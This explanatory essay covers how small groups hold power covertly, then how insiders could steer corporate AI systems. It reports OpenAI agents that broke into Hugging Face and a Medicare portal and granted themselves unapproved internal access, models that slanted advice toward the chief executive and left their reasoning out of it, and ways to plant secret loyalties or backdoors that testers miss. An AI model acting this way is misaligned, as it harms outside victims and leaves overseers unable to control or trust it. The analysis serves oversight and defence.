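Any group that controls an office without holding it must keep working to maintain that control, through bribes, threats, appointments or propaganda. The people the office is supposed to serve far outnumber the group and could, in principle, work just as hard to keep control themselves. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses a mathematical model to show why they usually don't. The model separates *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which a group gets from its wealth, its weapons or its ability to act together. These correspond closely to formal authority and effective control.

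The model has a small elite and a much larger body of citizens, and each period goes through the same steps:

1. Every person decides how much to spend on increasing the de facto power of their own group.
2. Chance strengthens or weakens the citizens, because large crowds sometimes organise effectively and sometimes don't. In a democracy, the citizens also get a fixed advantage.
3. The group with more total power chooses this period's economic rules and the next period's political system.

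Under rules that favour citizens, employers compete for workers and wages are high. Under rules that favour the elite, wages are lower and the elite keeps the difference. Suppose there are *L* citizens who each produce *A*, and *M* members of the elite. The elite's rules leave citizens a share λ of national income and waste a fraction δ of what the country could produce. Then:

- each member of the elite gains (1 − λ)(1 − δ)*AL*/*M* from having the elite's rules
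- each citizen loses [1 − λ(1 − δ)]*A*

A hypothetical example shows how much more each member of an elite can gain than each citizen loses. Ten million citizens produce $10,000 each, and the elite has ten members. If the elite takes 10% of income and nothing is wasted, each citizen loses $1,000. The total is $10 billion, or $1 billion for each elite member. If the elite's rules also waste a tenth of output, each member still gains $900 million, while each citizen loses $1,900.

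Ignoring the waste, suppose that every $1 million spent on influence raises a group's chance of winning by one percentage point. A member of the elite who spends $1 million can then expect to gain $10 million, while a citizen who spent the same could expect to gain $10. The citizens could raise the million by giving ten cents each, but one person's ten cents changes the odds so little that the giver can expect to gain only about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Each citizen does better by keeping the money and hoping that others pay. In the model's equilibrium, citizens spend nothing and win only when chance or their democratic advantage is enough.

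Reforms that give citizens more formal power may not help them. Suppose democracy gives citizens an advantage equal to $50 million of spending by a ten-member elite. If each member spends another $5 million, the elite regains its old odds of prevailing. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the elite will offset the whole advantage if its money is as effective in a democracy as it was before. If democracy makes the money less effective, the elite will offset only part of the advantage. Their example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained freedom and the vote, but landowners kept a system of low-wage plantation labour by taking away the vote, limiting workers' movement and using violence.

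In the model so far, an elite that wins in a democracy would then abolish it. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore add the assumption that overthrowing a political system takes more power than changing its economic policy. An elite may then be strong enough to choose economic policy but too weak to abolish the democracy. They call this "captured democracy", and it can last for many years.

In that version, the elite gets the policies it wants more often in a democracy than it would without one. It spends more because its money now buys both a better chance of setting policy and a chance of ending democracy. This odd result depends on a particular assumption about how the citizens' strength varies. It also requires citizens to value democracy for other benefits, or they would not choose to keep it.

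The elite can also lose in this model. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may stop spending and democracy may become permanent. The elite also spends less when it has less to gain. In the basic model, a larger elite is less likely to hold power because each member's share is smaller. Acemoglu and Robinson note that this may not hold more generally, since a larger elite also has more people to contribute.

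The model explains why a few people would work harder for control but not why they would do it secretly, since everyone in it knows who belongs to the elite. Secrecy would probably favour the few further, because people can't organise for a contest they don't know they are in. The shareholders of the invented AI company are in much the same position as the citizens. Each would gain little by finding out who really directs the company's AI, while the six employees could gain a great deal by directing it.

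### Why partners might leave the title to an outsider

The model treats the elite as one side whose members all want the same policy, but real partners may also want to get rid of each other. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews a 2008 model of a ruling group in which nobody can make a binding promise. Any members who together have more power than the rest can eliminate the rest and share the proceeds in proportion to their own power.

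Two partners are almost never safe together, because the stronger eliminates the weaker, but three can be. If A has 3 units of power, B has 4 and C has 5, A and B could together eliminate C. But A would then be alone with B, who is stronger, so A refuses. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs refuses for the same reason, so all three stay.

When D joins with 10 units, he is the strongest member, but A, B and C together have 12. D could beat any two of them, so none of them wants to be left in a group of three with him. A, B and C eliminate D and then live safely with one another. The model's inventors compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders removed soon after Stalin's death in 1953. Adding Stalin, with 20 units, makes the group of five stable. The others could remove him only with D's help, and they would then eliminate D.

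The model doesn't include offices, but adding one helps explain front men. Suppose the presidency gives its holder 6 units of power. If C takes it, he has 11 units against A and B's combined 7 and can eliminate both. If the three partners give it to an outsider with no other power, the outsider has 6 units against their combined 12, so they can still remove him. A and B should therefore prefer a weak outsider to C, though the outsider may use the office to build a following, as Hafiz did.

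### Why allies fail to stop a ruler

In the example, everyone knows exactly how much power the others have, but partners in a real government have to guess. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models what happens when they do. In the model, a dictator needs allies but can use his position to take power at their expense. Their only real defence is to threaten to remove him by force.

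Suppose a ruler replaces the commander of an important brigade. He may be filling a vacancy or preparing to push his allies aside. Say, again with invented numbers, that the allies have 100 units at stake and would lose 60 if he is seizing power and they don't rebel. A rebellion has a 40% chance of failing, in which case they would lose all 100, so the expected loss from rebelling is 40 units. If they knew he was seizing power, they would rebel, since 40 is less than 60. But if they think there is only a 30% chance that he is, the expected loss from waiting is 18 units, so they wait.

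If the ruler really was seizing power, he is now stronger and the next rebellion is more likely to fail. Once the chance of failure reaches 70%, allies are better off submitting than rebelling, even if they are sure of his intentions. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* describes this as the change from a "contested" autocracy, where allies can still threaten the ruler, to an "established" one, where they can't. Svolik expects few dictators to get that far, because each attempt risks provoking a rebellion. Stalin and Fidel Castro are among those who did.

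The same book shows how often a dictator's own associates bring him down. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost power by unconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
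| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include members of the government, the security forces and the leader's inner circle, and many of these removals involved civilians as well as soldiers. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or left by some other regular procedure, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of all dictators fall to insiders. It does suggest that a person who takes the top office has more to fear from colleagues than from popular uprisings, which is one reason to let someone else hold it. But colleagues can also turn on the person behind the office, as Assad did when he imprisoned Jadid, who had left the presidency to others.

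Svolik thinks that dictators and their allies can reduce the danger by setting up committees that meet regularly and have fixed rules. Allies who meet often can see what the ruler is doing, and it is obvious when he breaks the rules. This is harder for a covert group, which can meet but can't publish its membership or its rules. A member who is cheated by the others can't complain to a court. The secrecy that protects the group from outsiders also makes it harder for members to watch each other, which may partly explain why Syria's Military Committee produced so many plots against its own side.

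### Why a ruler fears a competent vizier

A ruler might try to prevent all this by choosing his subordinates carefully. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examine why he may deliberately choose mediocre ones. A vizier was a chief minister in many Muslim states, but in their model the word means any close deputy who could betray the ruler.

In the model, an enemy invites the vizier to join a plot. A more competent vizier is better at telling which plots are likely to succeed. Suppose that half of all plots have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The vizier's payoff is 100 for successful treason, -100 for failed treason, and 20 for loyalty.

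A vizier who judges plots poorly sees only an average 50% chance of success. Treason is worth nothing to him on average, so he takes the 20 he gets for staying loyal. A vizier who judges plots well refuses the weak ones and joins the strong ones, where treason is worth 80. He therefore betrays the ruler when betrayal is most likely to work. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers often give up competence to get loyalty, especially when they are weak and vulnerable.

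Their vizier helps someone else take power. Gehlbach describes a newer model he wrote with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the right-hand man can try to take power himself through a palace or military coup. That is closer to the threat Noriega's presidents faced, although a subordinate who controls a ruler already has much of what a coup would give him.

The argument also applies in reverse to a group choosing a front man. He has to look capable enough for people to accept him, but a capable man may notice when the group is weak and turn against it. Egypt's officers had this problem with Neguib. And if rulers avoid talented deputies, a talented deputy has good reason to look harmless. An office may also be easier for someone else to control if its holder has surrounded himself with mediocre people, because fewer of them will understand what is happening.

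None of this lets anyone predict when a particular deputy will turn on the leader. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called their model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The same is true of the other models here. They show that indirect rule can make sense for ambitious people who trust nobody, but not how often such people choose it.

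### How common is it?

To count cases of indirect rule, researchers first have to decide who really ran each country. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that this is often unclear in dictatorships, where people routinely break or ignore the formal rules.

*Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) sorts the world's governments into democracies and dictatorships, and divides the dictatorships into military, civilian and royal ones (QoG catalogue entry, *Classification of Political Regimes*). The type of dictatorship depends on who heads the government, so the dataset records the nominal head and the effective head separately. In communist states, the effective head is normally the party's general secretary, whoever is prime minister. When a general gives orders to a civilian president, the general is the effective head and the dictatorship counts as military.

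In a second dataset, *Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza try to identify the effective leader of every independent state. The first version covered 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. They start from the type of government, which usually points to the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party leader in a communist state. They choose someone else when the country's history shows that another person held power. These decisions take a lot of judgement, and a later version has almost 900 pages of case descriptions. Other researchers sometimes disagree with them. A later dataset on government ministers differs from *Archigos* on Syria between 1966 and 1970, when Jadid ruled from a party committee.

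A researcher could use these data to count the years in which the nominal and effective leaders were different people, but the count would include only known cases, most of them about as well known as Noriega's. It would leave out hidden control of a single ministry, army or company, because the datasets cover only national leaders. *Archigos* also lists one leader at a time, which makes a committee of equals hard to record. The count could also include false cases, if the compilers believed a rumour that someone other than the official leader held power.

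Cases of well-hidden rule are the hardest to count because they look like ordinary government. A researcher who relied on official announcements in the spring of 1963 would have recorded Lu'ayy al-Atasi, not the Military Committee, as Syria's ruler.

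## Who can steer a powerful AI system inside the organisation that runs it?

Somebody several levels below a company's executives may be able to change what its AI system does. An outsider trying to find out who directs the system would probably start with the company's published policies and list of executives, which show only who has formal authority.

People can steer an AI system at seven main points. They can shape the model itself through its training goals and data, and through its behaviour specification. They can change how it works day to day through its system prompt, its permissions to use tools and files, and the computing power it gets. They can also decide who may use which version, and what the board and the government hear about the system.

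Companies divide this work in different ways and publish little about it, so the table describes a plausible large developer, not a real one.

| Steering point | Who formally decides | Who can act in practice | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals and data | Chief executive and head of research; the safety committee approves the result | Training leads and their engineers | Other engineers on the team; testers |
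| Behaviour specification | Executives, sometimes with the board | Staff who write it and staff who turn it into training | Any reader, if the company publishes it; testers who compare it with the model |
| System prompt | Head of the product | Any employee with permission to edit it | Colleagues who review changes; users, if the model is public |
| Permissions and tools | Head of security and project managers | Administrators of the company's computers | Security staff; owners of any outside system the model reaches |
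| Computing power | Executives, through budgets | Managers who assign computers to projects | Teams that get less; finance staff |
| Who may use which version | Executives and the safety committee | Administrators of staff accounts; senior people who can insist on an exception | Colleagues without access, if they know the version exists |
| Reports to the board or government | The board or a regulator asks; the chief executive signs | Testers who supply the results; staff who draft the text | Directors or officials who can get the results by another route |

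### What the six employees could do

In the invented company, the chief executive might order a model that writes better software. The two training leads then choose the examples and rewards, or choose the people who do. No executive will read the examples, which may number in the millions. The safety committee judges only the finished model, using tests that another member of the group supervises.

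The six have little need to change the behaviour specification, since they can train a model that doesn't follow it. Someone who wanted a weaker specification could also argue for one openly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that is training a model to replace senior engineers. Some engineers ask for ethical limits on the model, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. Without anyone breaking a rule, the company ends up with a model that follows any legal instruction, including ones that could later help somebody seize power.

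The two employees who manage the computers are in charge of permissions and computing power. A model with permission to read information such as the company's code, write new code, and run that code can finish a project that would otherwise occupy a whole team. Using the model saves the company money, but it also removes the people who might have asked what the project was for.

Computing power affects how capable a model is as well as how fast it works. Davidson and his co-authors cite o1, which OpenAI announced in 2024. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% as OpenAI let it use more computing power on the problems. Whoever assigns the computers can therefore give one project much stronger AI than the rest of the company has, even if everyone uses the same weights. Other teams would notice if they suddenly had fewer computers, but they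 might not think it strange in a company where every team always wants more.

The directors may get a ten-page report on a model that testers spent weeks examining. The head of testing decides which results to include, and the employee who drafts the report decides how to describe them. The directors can request more information only if they know what to ask for.

In an ordinary company, people in these jobs check one another's work. Testers look for faults in what the training team has made, and the board learns what they found from the reports. The six have removed those checks by agreeing with each other, much as shared loyalty to Hanahoe in 1979 united army units that should not have been acting together.

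None of the group's six members works in security, finance or the product team. Security staff might see unusual activity on the company's computers, and other engineers on the training team might wonder about the data. Unless the six can do all the work themselves, they depend on dozens of colleagues not looking closely or not understanding what they see. Davidson and his co-authors expect this obstacle to shrink once AI systems do most of the research, because far fewer employees will need to be near the training process.

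### Two unapproved changes to Grok

The system prompt is the only place where the public has seen employees steer an AI system without approval. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

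Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who, he said, had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025) and had thought it would help. The company did not name the employee but said they used to work at OpenAI. xAI reversed the change after users reported it, and Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

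Three months later, in the early hours of 14 May, somebody altered the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, when users asked about other things. On 16 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", which it said had violated its internal guidelines and core values. The company had by then restored the earlier prompt, The Decoder reported. xAI already had a process for reviewing such changes, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

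After the May incident xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on each change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Neither incident comes close to covert control as the four tests define it, because each change was brief and affected one product. But by xAI's own account, a single employee could change what a chatbot with a very large audience would say about the company's owner. Outsiders have only xAI's word for who made the changes and why. This matters especially for the February instruction, which favoured Musk, because they can't tell whether the employee acted alone or followed an unrecorded request.

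Users noticed the changes because Grok is public and neither change was subtle. They could see the odd answers and compare them within hours. Publishing the prompts should make such changes easier to detect, provided that the published text is the one Grok actually receives. But the prompts don't show how Grok was trained, and publishing them wouldn't help with a model that only the company's own staff can use.

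### AI that only insiders can use

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report argues that the most advanced AI will exist first inside the companies that build it, and that almost nobody outside will know how those companies use it. It mentions the February change to Grok as a rough illustration of the danger. An employee who could write any system prompt for an internal model could tell it always to act in that employee's interest.

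"Privileged access" means the ability and permission to use a system before people outside the company can. The whole company might have it, or only certain teams, or only a handful of people. The smallest group could be the executives and the board, the executives without the board, or the chief executive alone. If the board is left out, it has formal authority over a technology it has never seen working.

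OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release in 2023. It had Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, for more than a year before making it available, partly out of caution. Companies need that time for testing, so a long delay is not in itself a sign that something is wrong.

Models inside a company may also have fewer restrictions. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with requests that the public version would refuse. They need these to find out the worst a model can do. A company also has less reason to perfect the safeguards on an internal model, because no customers will leave if it misbehaves.

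The main concern about power in the report is that a group could gain a great deal of it without anyone outside noticing. A company could use its best model to help design the next one. If most of the improvement came from better software, the company wouldn't have to buy many more chips or build new data centres, which outsiders can see. It could then keep the improved model to itself and use it to design another. The few people with access could end up with abilities that no regulator or rival knows about.

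Researchers estimate that better software cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of performance to a third each year, a threefold improvement. To illustrate how much AI help could speed this up, the report assumes a ninefold yearly improvement, a figure nobody has measured. Since 9<sup>1/2</sup> = 3, the company would then make an ordinary year's progress in six months. A rival that started level and kept to the old pace would be behind by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

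Stix and her co-authors also describe how a covert group might form when an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may intend from the start to use it for themselves, or they may drift into doing so from legitimate work. Corporate wrongdoing normally needs employees, who leave documents behind and sometimes talk, but here the model could do much of their work.

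All of this was speculative in April 2025, and the report says there was no public evidence about what permissions internal models had. There is now a little more evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into another company's computers, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI was running the model with reduced safeguards at the time. According to an OpenAI report quoted by CyberScoop, it "was only used by a small number of OpenAI personnel for internal research". So at least one leading company has had a powerful model that few of its own staff could use. Those employees had an ordinary reason to have access, and nothing suggests that they used the model to gain power.

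### Who gets the strongest version

Companies also limit access openly. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who want to do harm. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

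The security case for such limits is strong. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them before the software's owner fixes them. Each additional user might also misuse the model or have their account stolen. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies restrict internal use as well, setting each person's level of access according to what they need.

They also warn that when fewer people can use a model, fewer can say what it can do or what others are using it for. The six employees might welcome a strict access policy because it would give them a respectable reason to keep their colleagues away from the model. The board would probably approve the policy as a safety measure, and it might in fact improve safety.

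Davidson and his co-authors doubt that the limits would apply to everyone. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. A head of state or military leader could demand the same for national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse. These leaders could then have far better AI advice than anyone meant to check them, and they might be able to hide how good it was. When the report appeared in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

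Exclusive access to a new model matters more the faster AI improves. Today a model that the public gets four months late is only somewhat out of date. But a researcher who co-wrote the report estimates a 40% chance that, once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone would deliver three years' worth of progress at the recent pace in the first four months. A four-month delay would then be like the gap between GPT-2, which often couldn't keep a paragraph coherent, and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast about conditions that don't yet exist. If it is too high, exclusive access is worth less, because others would soon catch up.

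The limits on Astra and Mythos also differ from the exclusive access that worries these writers, because both companies announced them. Rivals and governments therefore know that the stronger versions exist and can ask who uses them. But a rule about which customers may use a model doesn't by itself restrict the staff who run it.

Some critics want far fewer limits. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski complains that a handful of private companies now decide who can work with the best models. He cites a 2026 Anthropic policy that let its product secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume it had the right to make that decision.

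He proposes a public research centre with enough computing power to work on advanced AI in the open. It would train people who could examine companies' claims, although he accepts that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest developers. It would do less to reduce the danger inside a company, because a few employees could still secretly use a better model than the one available to the public.

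### How late managers can learn what their systems did

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's managers twice learned long afterwards that the company's own agents had broken into outside computers. No covert group was involved in either case. OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions, and the agents were trying to complete tasks the company had given them. The incidents show how little the people in charge may know even when none of their staff is trying to deceive them.

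One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents looked for answers outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't have to stop.

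OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages the other team had seen in May. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

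OpenAI's security staff noticed something wrong in their systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that they found out when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents breaking the rules.

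By then the agents had also given themselves permissions inside OpenAI that no manager had approved. They had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI's managers formally decided what the agents could access, but for several days in July they didn't know what access the agents had.

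The delay was longer in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved some data that was not public, although OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the news from there, using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament:

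| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach | Days since it happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, from a review of old records | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet; OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office | 92 |

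OpenAI therefore knew for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. After the email arrived, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, partly because officials had to confirm the flaw and had classed the incident as low-impact.

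In the first case, the people who had seen the warning signs worked in a different part of the company from the people with the power to act on them. In the second, the evidence was in records that nobody read for weeks. A covert group would benefit from both of these ordinary failures without having to cause either. The Australian government was in an even weaker position than OpenAI's own managers because it depended on the company to tell it what had happened. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

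AI agents leave far more evidence of what they have done than the officers in Cairo did, which is a reason for some optimism. OpenAI could reconstruct events from its records months later. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had warned more than 100 organisations. But OpenAI began looking through its old records only after the attack on Hugging Face became public. In the invented company, two of the six manage the computers that hold such records, and a third would write the report on what the search found.

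## Could an AI system be made to serve a hidden group?

A group that controls what its superiors hear still needs other people to carry out its orders. Chun's takeover in South Korea depended on commanders willing to move their troops for him. A ruler who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them could refuse.

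Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could end rulers' dependence on people who might refuse orders, by letting rulers replace them with machines that wouldn't refuse. They give several examples of refusal checking power. Soldiers often won't take part in coups, and employees who report wrongdoing make it riskier for companies to break the law. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If software did the work of an army, soldiers' objections to an order would matter much less, and control of the army would depend much more on whose orders the software followed.

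In September 2026 Dean Ball, of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made a broader version of the argument, speaking only for himself. He writes that political power has always depended on labour. States need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and need taxes on what people earn and produce, so rulers have had to bargain with the population. Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. If autonomous weapons could do the fighting and data centres could generate the revenue, rulers might no longer need to bargain. Ball thinks people could then lose their power "even if the routine of voting for our representatives is maintained".

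Both versions of the argument concern AI that is much more capable than today's. A ruler would also still need people to build, repair and supply the machines until other machines could do those jobs. But he might not have to replace everyone. In Daniel Filan's August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a plotter might need only a tenth of the armed forces if the rest did nothing during the confusion.

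Automation could also make a coup harder, because developers could train an AI workforce to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who decides which orders the AI systems obey, and on whether anyone else knows what they decided.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and backdoors

An AI system with a *singular loyalty* openly puts obedience to one person or small group above the law and institutions. Davidson and his co-authors imagine an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

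This arrangement can be made openly. Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow the government to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. Leaders may want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, well before they think of seizing power. During a war or an emergency, fewer people would examine the systems they were buying.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the *principal*, while its operators, auditors and users don't know about the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2030. In the story, the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make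 every later system secretly loyal to him. Security testers find nothing, and the army deploys the systems. When the president moves towards a war that Reeves opposes, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a certain battlefield marking, and then fails to attack. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the signal and the response in advance, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to work out for itself what would help its principal, including in situations nobody had foreseen.

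These definitions of loyalty concern only what a model does. A model that kept no memory of past conversations could still favour the same six people in every new one. This answers an objection from one reader of Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), who argued that it is hard to say what an AI application's loyalty would be because it lacks the continuity of a person.

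Of the three, only a singular loyalty is public, so by itself it fails the third of the four tests for covert control. It could still help a covert group. A group that controlled the head of state in the first example would also control his robots. Davidson and his co-authors also expect that people would most likely use a company's openly obedient AI systems to produce secretly loyal ones, as Reeves did.

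### Do today's models already favour the boss?

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether models give different business advice depending on whom they report to. In April 2026 they asked eight models from eight developers how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as a research programme. The models had instructions to be objective, and they could see that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just above this target in half of the trials and just below it in the other half. Two sentences in the system prompt stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

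When the forecast fell just short, models had some reason to recommend cuts whoever they reported to. But those that reported to the chief executive recommended extra cuts worth about 8% of the budget, or about $6,000 on a $75,000 programme, compared with about 4% for those that reported to the auditor. This difference was too small to confidently rule out chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), though the evidence was stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive with the board and the auditor combined.

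A follow-up experiment with four models gave clearer evidence. Each model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The extra cuts came to about 12% of the budget when the chief executive would benefit and about 4% when the other executive would. When a cut could not affect the bonus, the forecast made no detectable difference.

The effect was modest and uneven. Three of the eight models didn't show it, and several of the eight were already old by the time of the test. The models that showed it favoured whoever the prompt named as the boss, which resembles a weak singular loyalty that arises without anyone asking for it. In one trial, the model calculated the bonus in its written reasoning and remarked that the bonus should not drive the decision, but its advice to the chief executive left out both the calculation and the remark. According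 to So and Imas, this one example can't show why the reasoning and the advice differ. However, a board that saw only the advice could not have known that the bonus had come up.

### The argument for secret loyalty

The claim that a covert group could gain power through a secretly loyal AI system rests on five premises:

1. Insiders can shape what a model aims at.
2. The people who test the model don't discover the aim.
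3. The model helps to build its successors and passes the aim on to them.
4. Governments or armies adopt the successors.
5. The successors favour the group when it matters.

The third premise isn't necessary, because a government might adopt the first altered model directly. But if it is true, a few people at one company would need to act only once, and the effects could reach systems none of them had worked on.

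Most of the published work on secret loyalty comes from a small circle of researchers. The paper by Kwon and colleagues has twelve authors, including Davidson, Banerjee and several of the researchers who have run the experiments. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently, though they have also raised many of the best objections.

### Giving a model a hidden aim

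Developers openly shape their models' goals every day, so the first premise is true in a weak sense. Banerjee and Aarne rank the covert ways of doing this by sophistication. The crudest is a political slant, such as a tendency to praise the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can find it by asking enough political questions, because it shows up everywhere.

Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors already feasible. They report that in 2025 a security researcher working alone planted one in DeepSeek's R1, a model in public use, and that it let users get past the model's safeguards.

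The most sophisticated form is a model that schemes for its principal in all kinds of situations without needing a signal. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but may acquire these abilities in the near future. A contributor to the online discussion *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* also sees an important gap between a model that subtly favours someone and one that reasons strategically on that person's behalf.

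The closest thing to a real case is crude. Kwon and colleagues mention a leading model, already in public use, that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders discovered this, and looking up a person's opinions falls far short of plotting to give that person power.

Training can also have unintended effects. Banerjee cites an experiment in which models trained on examples of insecure computer code came to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans, though the examples contained nothing of the sort. He writes that a model trained to nudge conversations about Korea towards the views of Kim Jong Un might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal the manipulation. But he doubts that this will be much of an obstacle, because in two recent experiments the trained behaviour did not spread in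 this way.

A hidden aim also has to survive later training. Companies keep training their models after release, and hundreds of the six employees' colleagues would be changing the same model. Their ordinary training may erase the aim without their knowing it was there.

### Would the testers notice?

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that it would still be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers could already train a model to deceive users about its intentions, but the training took a great deal of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover.

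Davidson gave Filan further reasons for doubt that August. Models' personalities were still haphazard, and a company couldn't predict what its own employees or customers might test. Records of the training data might survive. A copy of the model weights might survive too, and somebody could then discover the loyalty five years later with a test that hadn't existed when the model was trained.

The experiments on detection use models that researchers have altered on purpose. In the best known, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained backdoors into models and found that these could survive safety training, the stage at which developers try to remove harmful behaviour. Safety training that used inputs designed to provoke the harmful behaviour could leave the backdoor in place but better hidden.

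Later work, reviewed briefly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), was more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents like Hubinger's. It is still unknown whether the same measurements would work on a model whose makers had prepared for them.

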